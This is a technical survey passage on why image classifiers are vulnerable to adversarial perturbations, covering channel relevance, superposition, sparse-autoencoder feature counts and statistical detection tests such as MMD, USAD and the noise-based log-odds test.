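Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, use this weight to measure the channel's relevance to the class. They call a channel positively relevant if the weight is above zero and negatively relevant otherwise, so a channel with no effect counts as negatively relevant. In earlier layers, where no single weight connects a channel to a logit, they use the slope of the logit with respect to the channel's activation.

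A ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 was tested on clean pictures and under a 20-step PGD attack, which reduced its accuracy to 0%. The 512 channels in the layer before the classifier were sorted by their weights for each class. Each channel's average activation was then measured on clean and attacked pictures, along with how often it exceeded 1% of the largest channel's activation, the threshold for counting as active. Clean pictures activated the positively relevant channels strongly and often, while attacked pictures amplified the negatively relevant ones. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022) adds that attacks also under-activate the positively relevant channels.

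Weakening channels that support the true class and strengthening channels that count against it both lower its logit, and both can raise another class's logit. Suppose a network has two channels, two classes and no biases. The true class has weights (1, −0.5) and the wrong class has weights (−0.5, 1). A clean image with activations (4, 1) has logits of 3.5 for the true class and −1 for the wrong class. If an attack changes the activations to (2, 5), the logits become −0.5 and 4. Half of the true class's fall of 4 comes from the weaker first channel and half from the stronger second one. The second channel also accounts for 4 of the 5 points that the wrong class gains. Sorting channels by the true class's weights reveals the weakened first channel but not the strengthened second one.

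The sign of a weight is also partly arbitrary, because adding the same amount to a channel's weight for every class can turn a negative weight positive without changing any predicted probability. Weight decay limits this by pushing the sum of those weights towards zero.

According to Yan and colleagues, Bai and colleagues had already found that attacked images activate channels more uniformly than clean ones. Bai and colleagues' defence, channel-wise activation suppressing, adjusts each channel by its estimated importance. Yan and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues never showed that the suppressed channels are the ones attacks over-activate.

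Adversarial training made the activations on attacked pictures more like those on clean ones, and accuracy under attack rose to 46.6%. But many negatively relevant channels, including about 150 of those ranked between 350th and 512th, were still much more active on attacked pictures. The benefit varied between classes, with 69.0% accuracy on automobiles and 16.7% on cats. The most active channels usually had the largest weights for automobiles, but ranked only between 26th and 125th for cats.

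To test whether these mismatches matter, Yan and colleagues built a module that scales each channel according to its relevance, reducing negatively relevant channels to near zero. The true class is unknown when the network is in use, so a small extra classifier makes a provisional prediction, and the module uses each channel's relevance to its top few classes. Combined with adversarial training, the module raised ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD by 4 percentage points. This supports the idea that over-active channels contribute to errors, although the extra classifier could also help in other ways.

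### What the most affected units detect

Weights show which classes a channel affects, but not what it responds to. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, which introduced the promotion–suppression ratio, uses network dissection to study what channels respond to. This method compares each channel's grid of activations (a "unit") with images in which people have labelled the pixels that show a given colour, texture, object part or object.

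The method enlarges a unit's activation grid to the size of the picture and marks the positions where the activation is in the unit's top 5% across the dataset. The score for a concept is the number of pixels in both the marked area and the concept, divided by the number in either. If the marked area covers 100 pixels, lamps cover 200 and 60 are in both, the score for "lamp" is 60/240, or 0.25. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds the low threshold of 0.04.

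Xu's team attacked the pictures with untargeted PGD and measured how much each unit's marked area changed in four layers of a ResNet-152. They took the 10 to 100 most affected units in each layer and compared their concept scores with those of random groups of the same size. In most of these comparisons, the affected units matched human concepts significantly better (p < 0.05). The link was stronger in the two deeper layers, where more of the affected units detected objects and their parts. In the shallower layers, most affected units detected colours and textures.

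Two targeted attacks also affected individual units. One changed "table lamp" to "studio couch", and the other changed "airliner" to "seashore". In the deepest layer tested, the lamp and airplane detectors weakened and the sofa and beach detectors strengthened. In the early layers, a detector for orange, a colour associated with lamplight, responded less after the first attack. A detector for blue responded equally well before and after the second, presumably because both sky and sea are blue.

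These two examples show true-class suppression and target promotion in the same images, but they don't show how common the pattern is. Switching off sensitive units that detect concepts related to the target made the network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images, which is preliminary evidence that these units contribute to its vulnerability.

### Superposition

Network dissection interprets single units, but a network may spread each concept over many units. In this view, a feature is a property of the input, such as "has fur", that the network represents as a direction in activation space. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, an arrangement researchers call superposition. It works well on ordinary pictures because most features are absent from any one picture. Stevinson and colleagues cite an ImageNet ResNet-18, which computes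 1,000 logits from 512 activations, so its class directions must overlap.

Suppose feature i has the direction vᵢ and is present with strength aᵢ. The activation vector is h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, and with directions of length 1, the network reads off feature j as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum on the right is interference from other features.

In two dimensions, let "fur" have the direction (1, 0), "stripes" (0.6, 0.8) and "wheels" (−0.8, 0.6). A picture with fur at strength 1 and nothing else has activations (1, 0). The reading is 1 for fur, but also 0.6 for stripes and −0.8 for wheels. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.6 from each reading and setting negative results to zero. If an attacker then adds wheels at strength 0.2, the activations move to (0.84, 0.12), and the reading for fur falls from 1 to 0.84, even though the fur hasn't changed. The reading for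 stripes stays at 0.6 because the stripes and wheels directions are perpendicular.

An attacker can exploit many overlaps between feature directions at once. Suppose 100 features have directions of length 1 spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps of any one direction with all 100, including itself, then add up to 100/20 = 5. The most effective attack on a target feature changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. This moves the target's reading √5, or about 2.2, times as far as an equally large change to the target alone. Without superposition, this factor would be 1.

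*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that the vulnerability of small networks to attack closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper leaves open how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments using networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features when each one is rarer in the training data, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often features occurred. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

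Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Many of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suggest that robustness depends on how the feature directions are arranged as well as how many there are.

Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which they could recompute the correct answer after an attack. Each input contains some evidence for every class, the correct class is the one with the most evidence, and the network has to pass the input through a layer whose size they varied. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the prediction without changing the correct class. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack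 was 98.7% for two classes and 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it was 92.0% for five classes and 33.5% for twenty.

The overlaps also predicted the form of the attacks. To move the network from class s to class t, the best perturbation changes each input value i in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

where vᵢ is the direction that this value adds to the narrow layer. The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with 0 for random directions.

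These experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it explains most of the vulnerability of real image classifiers. One result on CIFAR-10 suggests that overlap in the last layer doesn't explain most of it. Narrowing that layer of a transformer from ten dimensions to two raised the average overlap between class directions from 0.12 to 0.61, but accuracy under a small PGD attack barely changed, from 13.8% to 11.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 57.6%.

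Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures fell along with clean accuracy. But the transformer was already very easy to attack when its class directions hardly overlapped. The main weakness may be in earlier layers, where nobody knows the true features in advance.

### Counting active features

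Researchers can estimate the features in those layers with sparse autoencoders, which Horiba and colleagues also used to find patch features in robot models. If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features that a clean image would leave inactive. Gorton and Lewis tested this on an ImageNet ResNet-18. The table gives the number of active features per image, averaged over 100,000 images of each kind.

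| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Under PGD, the excess of active features generally grew with depth, and in the last stage attacked images had 2.8 times as many as clean ones. FGSM had its largest effect in the early layers and almost none in the last stage. The PGD result fits Bai and colleagues' finding that attacks activate channels more uniformly. Dietterich and Guyer found the opposite for pictures of new classes, which had fewer strong features than pictures of known ones.

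The counts don't prove that interference is the cause. Many-step PGD often raises the winning logit far above its clean level, which usually requires larger activations. A sparse autoencoder switches a feature on when the feature's input passes a threshold, so larger activations can raise the count even if their direction stays the same. Rescaling the attacked activations to their clean length before counting would test this explanation. The counts also lack a comparison with random noise of the same size as the attack, which would show whether any small disturbance has a similar effect.

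Stevinson and colleagues included random noise in a preliminary study of a CLIP transformer, using sparse autoencoders with 49,152 features per layer. They took 10,000 correctly classified images and successfully attacked versions of them, and compared the number of active features, their average strength and how many were shared with the original image. They published histograms of the feature counts for original, attacked and noisy images, and presented them as a guide for later work rather than a firm result.

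They also checked whether the autoencoders preserve the attack. They replaced the activations at one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction, then ran the rest of the model. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Images | No autoencoder | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 86 |
| Attacked | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
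| Random noise | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 85 |

The attacks almost always still worked after reconstruction, so the autoencoder's features capture most of what misleads the model. Reconstruction at layer 11 restored the right label for 11% of the attacked images but caused errors on 14% of the originals.

### Interference or non-robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2019. They argued that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that tiny changes to the picture can alter. Under this explanation, an attack towards "cat" adds a pattern that is common in pictures of cats, even if people can't see it.

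Gorton and Lewis describe a training experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues adversarially perturbed pictures towards a wrong class and labelled them with that class, so a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". A network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures learned to classify clean ones correctly, so the perturbations must have contained useful information about the classes.

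Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition could also explain this. An attack towards "cat" activates a mixture of useful features that overlap with "cat" in the original network, and a new network could learn from that mixture. But this seems to require that the same features overlap in both networks. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, attacks made for one network fooled another 98% of the time when the data led both to arrange their features in nearly the same way, but only 5% of the time when the arrangements were largely unrelated. Image classifiers with the same design and training data tend to have similar overlaps between class directions, so the explanation is plausible for them.

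Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature's fragility as a property of the pattern in the data, but Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that determine the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

The most direct test would be to reduce superposition in a network while keeping the training data and useful patterns the same. If attacks became much harder, interference would be the better explanation. The artificial tasks come close, but their data contain no fragile patterns like those Ilyas and colleagues describe, so they can't test the rival account. Gorton and Lewis note that nobody has a way to control superposition in real image classifiers.

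Adversarial training provides indirect evidence. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately. They take this as a sign of reduced superposition and could think of no other cause. However, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) cites earlier work that traced the reduction to robust models representing fewer features and found that most of the dropped features were non-robust. The account by Ilyas and colleagues would predict this, but the finding also fits the superposition account if the features that overlap most are the easiest to attack. Distinguishing the two accounts would require measuring how fragile each pattern is without relying on the network that represents it.

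Another possible test is to check whether attacks transfer between networks that learned from the same pictures but arranged their features differently. If attacks still transferred well, shared patterns in the data would be the more likely reason. Stevinson and colleagues may have suitable networks. When they adapted a transformer pretrained on millions of other pictures to CIFAR-10, the order of the class directions varied randomly from run to run. But the networks would also need to differ in their earlier layers, which is difficult to arrange if they all start from the same trained model.

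### Changes that never reach the logits

Much of what an attack changes inside a network may not affect its output. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 penultimate activations has only ten logits, so the activations can change in at least 502 mutually perpendicular directions without affecting any logit.

This hidden change is hard to measure directly because the scale of an activation is arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a channel's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the outputs exactly the same. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) therefore measures how much each pixel value contributes to each logit, which does not depend on that scale.

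For an ordinary ReLU network, the contribution of pixel value xᵢ to class k is xᵢ times the slope of zₖ with respect to xᵢ. The knowledge matrix M has one row per class and one column per pixel value, plus a column for the combined effect of the biases. Each row adds up exactly to that class's logit. If an attack changes the matrix by ΔM and the logits by Δz, the squared size of the change splits into two parts:

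‖ΔM‖² = ‖Δz‖² / (d + 1) + ‖Q‖²

Here d is the number of pixel values. The first term is the smallest change to the matrix that could produce the new logits. The matrix Q holds the remaining changes, which cancel out within each row and so don't affect the logits.

In an example with one class and three pixel values, the pixel values contribute 2, 1 and 0 to the logit before an attack and the biases contribute 1, so the logit is 4. After the attack, the pixel values contribute 5, −1 and −1 and the biases contribute 2, so the logit is 5. The four contributions change by 3, −2, −1 and 1, and the squares of these changes sum to 15. The logit changes by 1, so the visible part of this sum is 1²/4 = 0.25 and the invisible part is the remaining 14.75.

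Armenta summarises each attack by its coherence, A = ‖Δz‖²/‖ΔM‖², which is 1/15 in this example. Changing a single pixel value gives A = 1 as long as no unit switches on or off. A value below 1 means the changes to the contributions largely cancel. The table gives the median A for three ImageNet networks, with each entry based on up to 200 pairs of clean and attacked images.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
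|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.100 | 0.216 | 0.203 |
| APGD | 0.113 | 0.192 | 0.228 |
| FGSM | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| Square | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| DeepFool | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

Even at the highest value, 0.228, the visible part is only about 1.5 millionths of the squared change. The fraction is so small largely because the matrix has 150,529 columns, so a change to one pixel value with A = 1 has a visible part of just 1/150,529. The coherence is easier to interpret, and it isn't always low. Its median for PGD was 1.72 on AlexNet and 1.25 on VGG, two older networks.

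The order of the attacks mostly reflects how far past the decision boundary each one goes. The change in the matrix varied much less between attacks than the change in the logits did, so an attack that barely changes the logits can still change the pixel contributions a lot.

The way ReLU units switch on may explain part of this. A unit's activation is zero at the moment it switches on, so the logits do not jump, but their slopes do. The pixels that feed the unit suddenly gain positive and negative contributions, which cancel exactly when the bias is included. In a pilot study on VGG, images with more switched units had lower coherence after Armenta controlled for the size of the logit change (rank correlations between −0.30 and −0.34). Armenta still treats this mechanism as a conjecture. Random noise or an ordinary change of scene could also switch many units, so low coherence alone does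 not show that an image was attacked.

The extra information in the matrix didn't make attacks easier to detect either. On an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, Armenta compared detectors that used knowledge matrices with detectors that used penultimate activations. The activations worked better with five of the six types of detector and on all 16 attacks.

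## Testing whether a group of inputs is abnormal

A shift too small to identify one bad picture can still be clear in a group, as with the averages over 25 BIM digits. A two-sample test extends this idea to whole pictures or activation vectors. The defender compares each new batch with a reference set of clean inputs. The null hypothesis is that both groups come from the same distribution, and the defender flags the batch if the data make this implausible.

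The t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compare groups of inputs when each input is represented by a single number. Images and feature vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers each, so comparing groups of them requires a distance between groups of vectors.

### From distances to a p-value

The most common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two inputs into a similarity score. The Gaussian kernel is

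k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / b²)

It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth b sets how quickly it falls. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

where x and x′ are two different clean inputs, and y and y′ are two different inputs from the new batch. If both groups come from one distribution, inputs are on average as similar to the other group as to their own, and the result is close to zero. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it is exactly zero only if the distributions are identical.

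The energy distance uses the distances directly:

ED = 2 · mean ‖x − y‖ − mean ‖x − x′‖ − mean ‖y − y′‖

The energy distance is the MMD formula with −‖x − y‖ as the similarity score. It compares two groups of inputs and needs no logits, so it is unrelated to the energy of a classifier despite its name.

Suppose three clean digits have maximum logits of 14, 15 and 16, and three new ones have 10, 11 and 12. The mean distance is 4 between the groups and 1.33 within each group, so ED = 8 − 1.33 − 1.33 = 5.33. With b = 2, the mean similarity is 0.64 within each group and 0.07 between them, so MMD² is about 1.14.

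These values are hard to judge on their own, because their usual size depends on the data, the bandwidth and the number of inputs. A permutation test provides the comparison:

1. Compute the distance between the reference set and the batch.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, and divide them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the shuffled groups, and repeat this R times.
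4. Set p = (1 + the number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original) / (R + 1).

If the batch is clean, the original grouping is one more random split, so its distance will rarely be among the largest. Flagging batches with p ≤ 0.05 therefore gives false alarms on at most 5% of clean batches.

In the example, there are only 20 ways to split the six values, so we can check them all. The split (14, 15, 10) and (16, 11, 12) gives an ED of −1.33 and an MMD² of −0.11. Estimates from small samples can fall below zero. Only the original split and the same split with the groups swapped reach the original values, so p = 2/20 = 0.1. This is the lowest p-value possible with three inputs per group, however far apart the groups are. Getting below 0.05 takes at least four per group, which gives 70 splits and a minimum p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. With 50 per group there are about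 10²⁹ splits, so researchers use a random sample of them.

### Batches of 10 to 100 inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues applied this kind of test to adversarial inputs in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). They argued that adversarial inputs must have a different distribution from clean ones, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. But this argument does not determine how many inputs a test needs to detect the difference.

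The test runs on raw inputs, such as pixels, rather than activations, so it works with any type of classifier. The experiments used MNIST and two datasets without images. DREBIN has 955 yes-or-no features for each Android app, and some of the apps are malicious. MicroRNA has five measurements for each sample of blood serum from people with and without breast cancer.

The adversarial inputs came from FGSM and three other attacks. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) repeatedly picks the most useful feature to change, and it altered about 20 pixels per digit. The other two attacks target simpler classifiers. One moves inputs across the boundary of a linear support vector machine (SVM), and the other changes the features that a decision tree checks, which on MNIST meant changing about one pixel.

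The group first measured distances on MNIST, averaged over sets of 1,000 digits. These distances are above zero even for clean digits, so only their difference from the clean row is informative.

| Digits | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| FGSM, step 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
| FGSM, step 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| JSMA | 0.140 | 137.6 |
| Decision tree attack | 0.100 | 130.7 |
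| SVM attack | 0.524 | 186.3 |
| Mirrored | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Blurred | 1.021 | 128.5 |
| Subsampled | 2.159 | 102.7 |

Attacks that change many pixels stand out on both maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and energy distance, while the decision tree attack does not. Blurring and subsampling, which are not adversarial, raised MMD more than any attack did but lowered the energy distance, so the two measures can give conflicting results for the same images.

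Grosse and colleagues used MMD with a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 rounds of resampling and a threshold of 0.05. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size only if the test flagged it in all 200 repetitions. The table shows the smallest batch size that met this standard.

| Data | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | Not detected with 500 |
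| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | Not tested | 50 |

The test accepted clean batches about 95% of the time at every batch size, as expected from its threshold. The FGSM and SVM results on DREBIN are less impressive than they look, because both attacks give fractional values to yes-or-no features, and a much simpler check would catch those values.

Comparing inputs only with clean ones of the same class reduced the batch size needed to detect JSMA inputs on MNIST from 100 to 50. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the predicted or the original class works better. In practice, a defender would know only the predicted class.

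### Why the representation matters

The FGSM step of 0.275 on MNIST is more than a quarter of the pixel range, far larger than the bounds that later studies use on photographs. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Gao, Liu and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and smaller perturbations, and it failed to detect the attacks. Carlini and Wagner had reported the same failure in 2017.

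A likely reason is that a small perturbation barely changes the pixel distances between pictures. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it by 1.7. If it was 17 away from an unrelated picture, and the perturbation is at right angles to the line between them, the new distance is √(17² + 1.7²), or about 17.1. The similarity scores computed from pixels then stay almost the same, and so does MMD. The same perturbation can move the penultimate features from the region of one class into that of another, which changes many of the scores computed from those features.

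Gao and colleagues compared penultimate features instead, because MMD between clean and attacked pictures was larger there than at the earlier layers they measured. Their test, SAMMD, also uses part of each batch to tune the kernel. It detected more attacked batches than the pixel tests did under each of the six attacks. To isolate the effect of the features, they gave a tuned pixel test the same resampling method as SAMMD, and SAMMD still performed better.

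This choice also matters for changes other than attacks. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared pixels with several compressed representations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using changes such as FGSM, random noise and the removal of pictures from one class. Tests on the outputs of a trained classifier worked best overall. One version runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's softmax probability and flags the batch if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. The division compensates for running many tests, each of which could raise a false alarm.

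A test on any compressed representation will also miss some differences, because different inputs can produce the same output. For instance, softmax probabilities don't change if every logit in a batch rises by 10, so a test on those probabilities could not detect the shift.

Other features are too sensitive. Gao and colleagues tried MMD on Mahalanobis distances and on a measure of how densely neighbouring inputs surround each input. Both versions flagged far more than 5% of clean batches, which makes them useless as tests.

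Ordinary shuffling also requires independent inputs. If an attacker makes four versions of each photograph, the batch contains groups of near-copies, and the p-values are no longer reliable. SAMMD replaces shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by correlated random numbers to imitate the dependence between inputs. This brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% in the paper's experiments.

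Using activations does not make a test secure. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) defeated such tests with attacks made to match the distribution of activations on clean inputs.

### Spread and response to noise

SAMMD often misses attacks in small batches. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MMD itself, which compares the centres of two groups in the space defined by the kernel. Its test, uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection, compares two other properties of the penultimate features.

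One is how widely the features spread within each group. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread is one minus the mean similarity between two members:

V = 1 − mean k(x, x′)

The variance discrepancy (VD) is the squared difference between the spreads of the reference set and the batch. In the example with maximum logits, both groups have a spread (V) of 0.36, so VD is zero even though they don't overlap. A batch of 12, 15 and 18 has the same average as the clean digits but a spread of 0.93, which gives a VD of 0.33. MMD² for this batch is −0.07, so MMD doesn't detect the wider spread, though it would with much more data.

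The other property is how the features respond to noise. The test adds slight random noise to a picture 200 times, computes the features each time, and uses a covariance matrix to record how they vary together. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) applies the MMD formula to these matrices instead of the pictures. Zhou and colleagues expected attacked pictures to have less stable features because attacks often leave them near a decision boundary.

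USAD combines the two values in a vector t:

T = tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t

The matrix Σ is the covariance of VD and PCD across clean batches. Accounting for this covariance puts the two measures on a common scale and avoids counting the evidence they share twice. A permutation test on T then gives the p-value.

The next table gives test power (the percentage of attacked batches flagged) for PGD attacks with a bound of 4/255 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL are recent tests that combine several kernels.

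| Test | 10 pictures | 20 pictures | 30 pictures | 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2 | 48.6 | 65.0 | 83.2 |
| MMD-FUSE | 52.4 | 89.2 | 99.4 | 100 |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 |
| PCD alone | 48.6 | 82.8 | 95.8 | 100 |
| VD alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| USAD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The combination added nothing here because spread alone was enough. It did help on a WideResNet-28 under the same attack, where VD flagged 32% of batches of 50, PCD 94% and USAD 96%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, USAD flagged 99% and SAMMD 45%. Very small perturbations were still hard to detect, and USAD's power on the ResNet-50 fell to 22% when the perturbation bound was 1/255.

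USAD's false alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 batches of 50 images was 3.8%, close to the intended 5%. The attacked batches contained only images that had fooled the network, so the power figures do not apply to batches that include failed attacks.

### Diluted batches

Real batches are likely to mix attacked and clean pictures. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of attacked pictures in batches of 50, again with a bound of 4/255. The table gives the percentage of batches flagged, and its last column is the false alarm rate.

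| Test | 100% attacked | 60% attacked | 40% attacked | 20% attacked | 0% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 82.8 | 34.4 | 19.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| MMD-DUAL | 100 | 80.6 | 27.4 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| VD alone | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 77.8 | 6.0 |
| USAD | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 35.0 | 3.8 |

When 20% of the inputs were attacked, the test that combined spread with the noise measure had less than half the power of the test that used spread alone. A combined test can therefore be worse than one using only its best measure when the other measure adds mostly random variation.

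The difference between the groups shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of attacked pictures. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size,

N = nm / (n + m)

for n reference pictures and m new ones. Halving the attacked share therefore requires about four times the effective sample. With 100 reference pictures, N is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. Past some point, a larger batch is of little use without a larger reference set.

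With 100 reference pictures and a stronger PGD attack, bounded at 8/255, USAD's power rose from 65% for batches of 50 pictures to 96% for batches of 1,000 when 10% of the batch was attacked. When 5% was attacked, power rose from 15% to 40%, and when 1% was attacked, it stayed near the false alarm rate.

### Finding the bad input, and harmless shifts

A flagged batch may contain one bad picture or many, and the p-value does not identify which pictures are bad. Zhou and colleagues show how to split VD and PCD into each picture's contribution, which could help a person decide what to inspect first. However, the false alarm guarantee applies only to the batch as a whole.

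To detect individual attacked inputs, Grosse and colleagues trained the classifier to put them in an extra class. On MNIST, a network trained on JSMA digits put 84% of new JSMA digits in this class, and 97% of FGSM digits made with a step of 0.275. A network trained on FGSM digits put only 10% of JSMA digits there. Unlike the batch test, this method depends on which attacks the defender expects and trains on.

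A low p-value also doesn't mean that anyone attacked the batch, because a new camera, different lighting or an unusual mix of classes can change the distribution. Rabanser and colleagues note that such changes happen constantly and are often harmless. They suggest training a second classifier to tell new inputs from reference ones, then having people label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier gets many of these wrong, the change is probably harmful.

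Zhou and colleagues tested a harmless shift with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes. VD flagged 9.8% of these batches and PCD 7.8%, somewhat above the intended 5%. When they raised the thresholds so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged, both measures still flagged more than 99% of PGD batches. Calibrating on harmless shifts can therefore reduce false alarms, but CIFAR-10.1 closely resembles the original photographs, and the PGD batches contained no clean pictures. A larger harmless shift, or attacked batches that included clean pictures, would make harmless and attacked batches harder to separate.

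## Testing one input by adding noise

A batch test needs dozens of inputs and doesn't identify the bad ones. A defender can test a single picture by making many copies of it, adding different random noise to each, and seeing how the network's outputs change. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) presents a test of this kind that uses only the logits.

### How the test works

Let y be the class that the network predicts for a picture x, and let k be any other class. The log-odds of k against y are

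fₖ(x) = zₖ(x) − z_y(x)

This equals the log of the ratio of the two softmax probabilities. It is negative because y has the highest logit. Adding noise η changes it by

gₖ(x, η) = fₖ(x + η) − fₖ(x)

A positive change means that class k has gained on the predicted class. Some gain is normal, since noise makes a network less sure of its answer even on clean pictures, and the usual gain differs between pairs of classes. Roth and colleagues therefore measure the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the change for each pair, using clean training pictures of class y and many draws of noise. The score for class k is the average change on the new picture, measured in these standard deviations:

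ḡₖ(x) = (mean over η of gₖ(x, η) − μₖ) / σₖ

Each pair of classes has its own threshold τₖ, and the test flags the picture if any score reaches its threshold. The test predicts that the original class is the one whose score exceeds its threshold by the most.

Suppose a network classifies two pictures as cats. One is a clean picture of a cat and the other is an attacked photograph of a dog, but both have logits of 14 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 3 for "frog". After noise is added, the logits average (13.2, 7.8, 4.1) for the clean picture and (12, 9, 5) for the attacked one. On clean pictures of cats, noise usually raises the log-odds of "dog" by 0.5 ± 0.5 and the log-odds of "frog" by 2 ± 1.

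| Picture | Class k | Log-odds before | Log-odds with noise | Change | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | dog | −6 | −5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Clean cat | frog | −11 | −9.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 2.5 |
| Attacked dog | dog | −6 | −3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Attacked dog | frog | −11 | −7 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

The test accepts the clean cat, flags the attacked picture and guesses that its true class is "dog". The log-odds of "frog" rose more than those of "dog", but a large rise for "frog" is normal in pictures of cats. On average, the network still favors "cat" for the noisy copies of the attacked picture, so checking only whether the label changes could miss the attack. The two pictures also have identical logits before noise is added, so no threshold on the maximum logit or energy could separate them.

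The experiments used noise from uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli (two-valued) distributions at several strengths. They tested 256 noisy copies of the input for each combination of distribution and strength, then took a majority vote at the end. A single well-chosen combination with fewer copies worked almost as well and was about ten times faster.

### Detection rates

The main tests used 20-step PGD, with a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of pictures flagged.

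| Network | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 0.8 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10, four layers | 1.4 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 1.9 | 99.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.8 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.3 | 99.9 |

The often-quoted figure of 99% true positives at 1% false positives on CIFAR-10 comes from the WideResNet result. The test's thresholds came from a held-out set that included attacked pictures, although the paper describes the test as independent of the attack. On the seven-layer network, the test still transferred to other attacks. It caught 96.1% of pictures from a version of PGD that limits the perturbation's overall length, with 1.0% false positives, and 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner pictures, with 4.8% false positives.

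Roth and colleagues trained a small classifier on the standardised scores to restore the original labels. On the WideResNet, this raised accuracy under PGD from 2.6% to 92.7% and barely changed accuracy on clean pictures. An adversarially trained version of the same network reached only 55.2% under PGD. This comparison favours the noise test, because PGD targeted the adversarially trained network directly but was not designed to evade the noise test.

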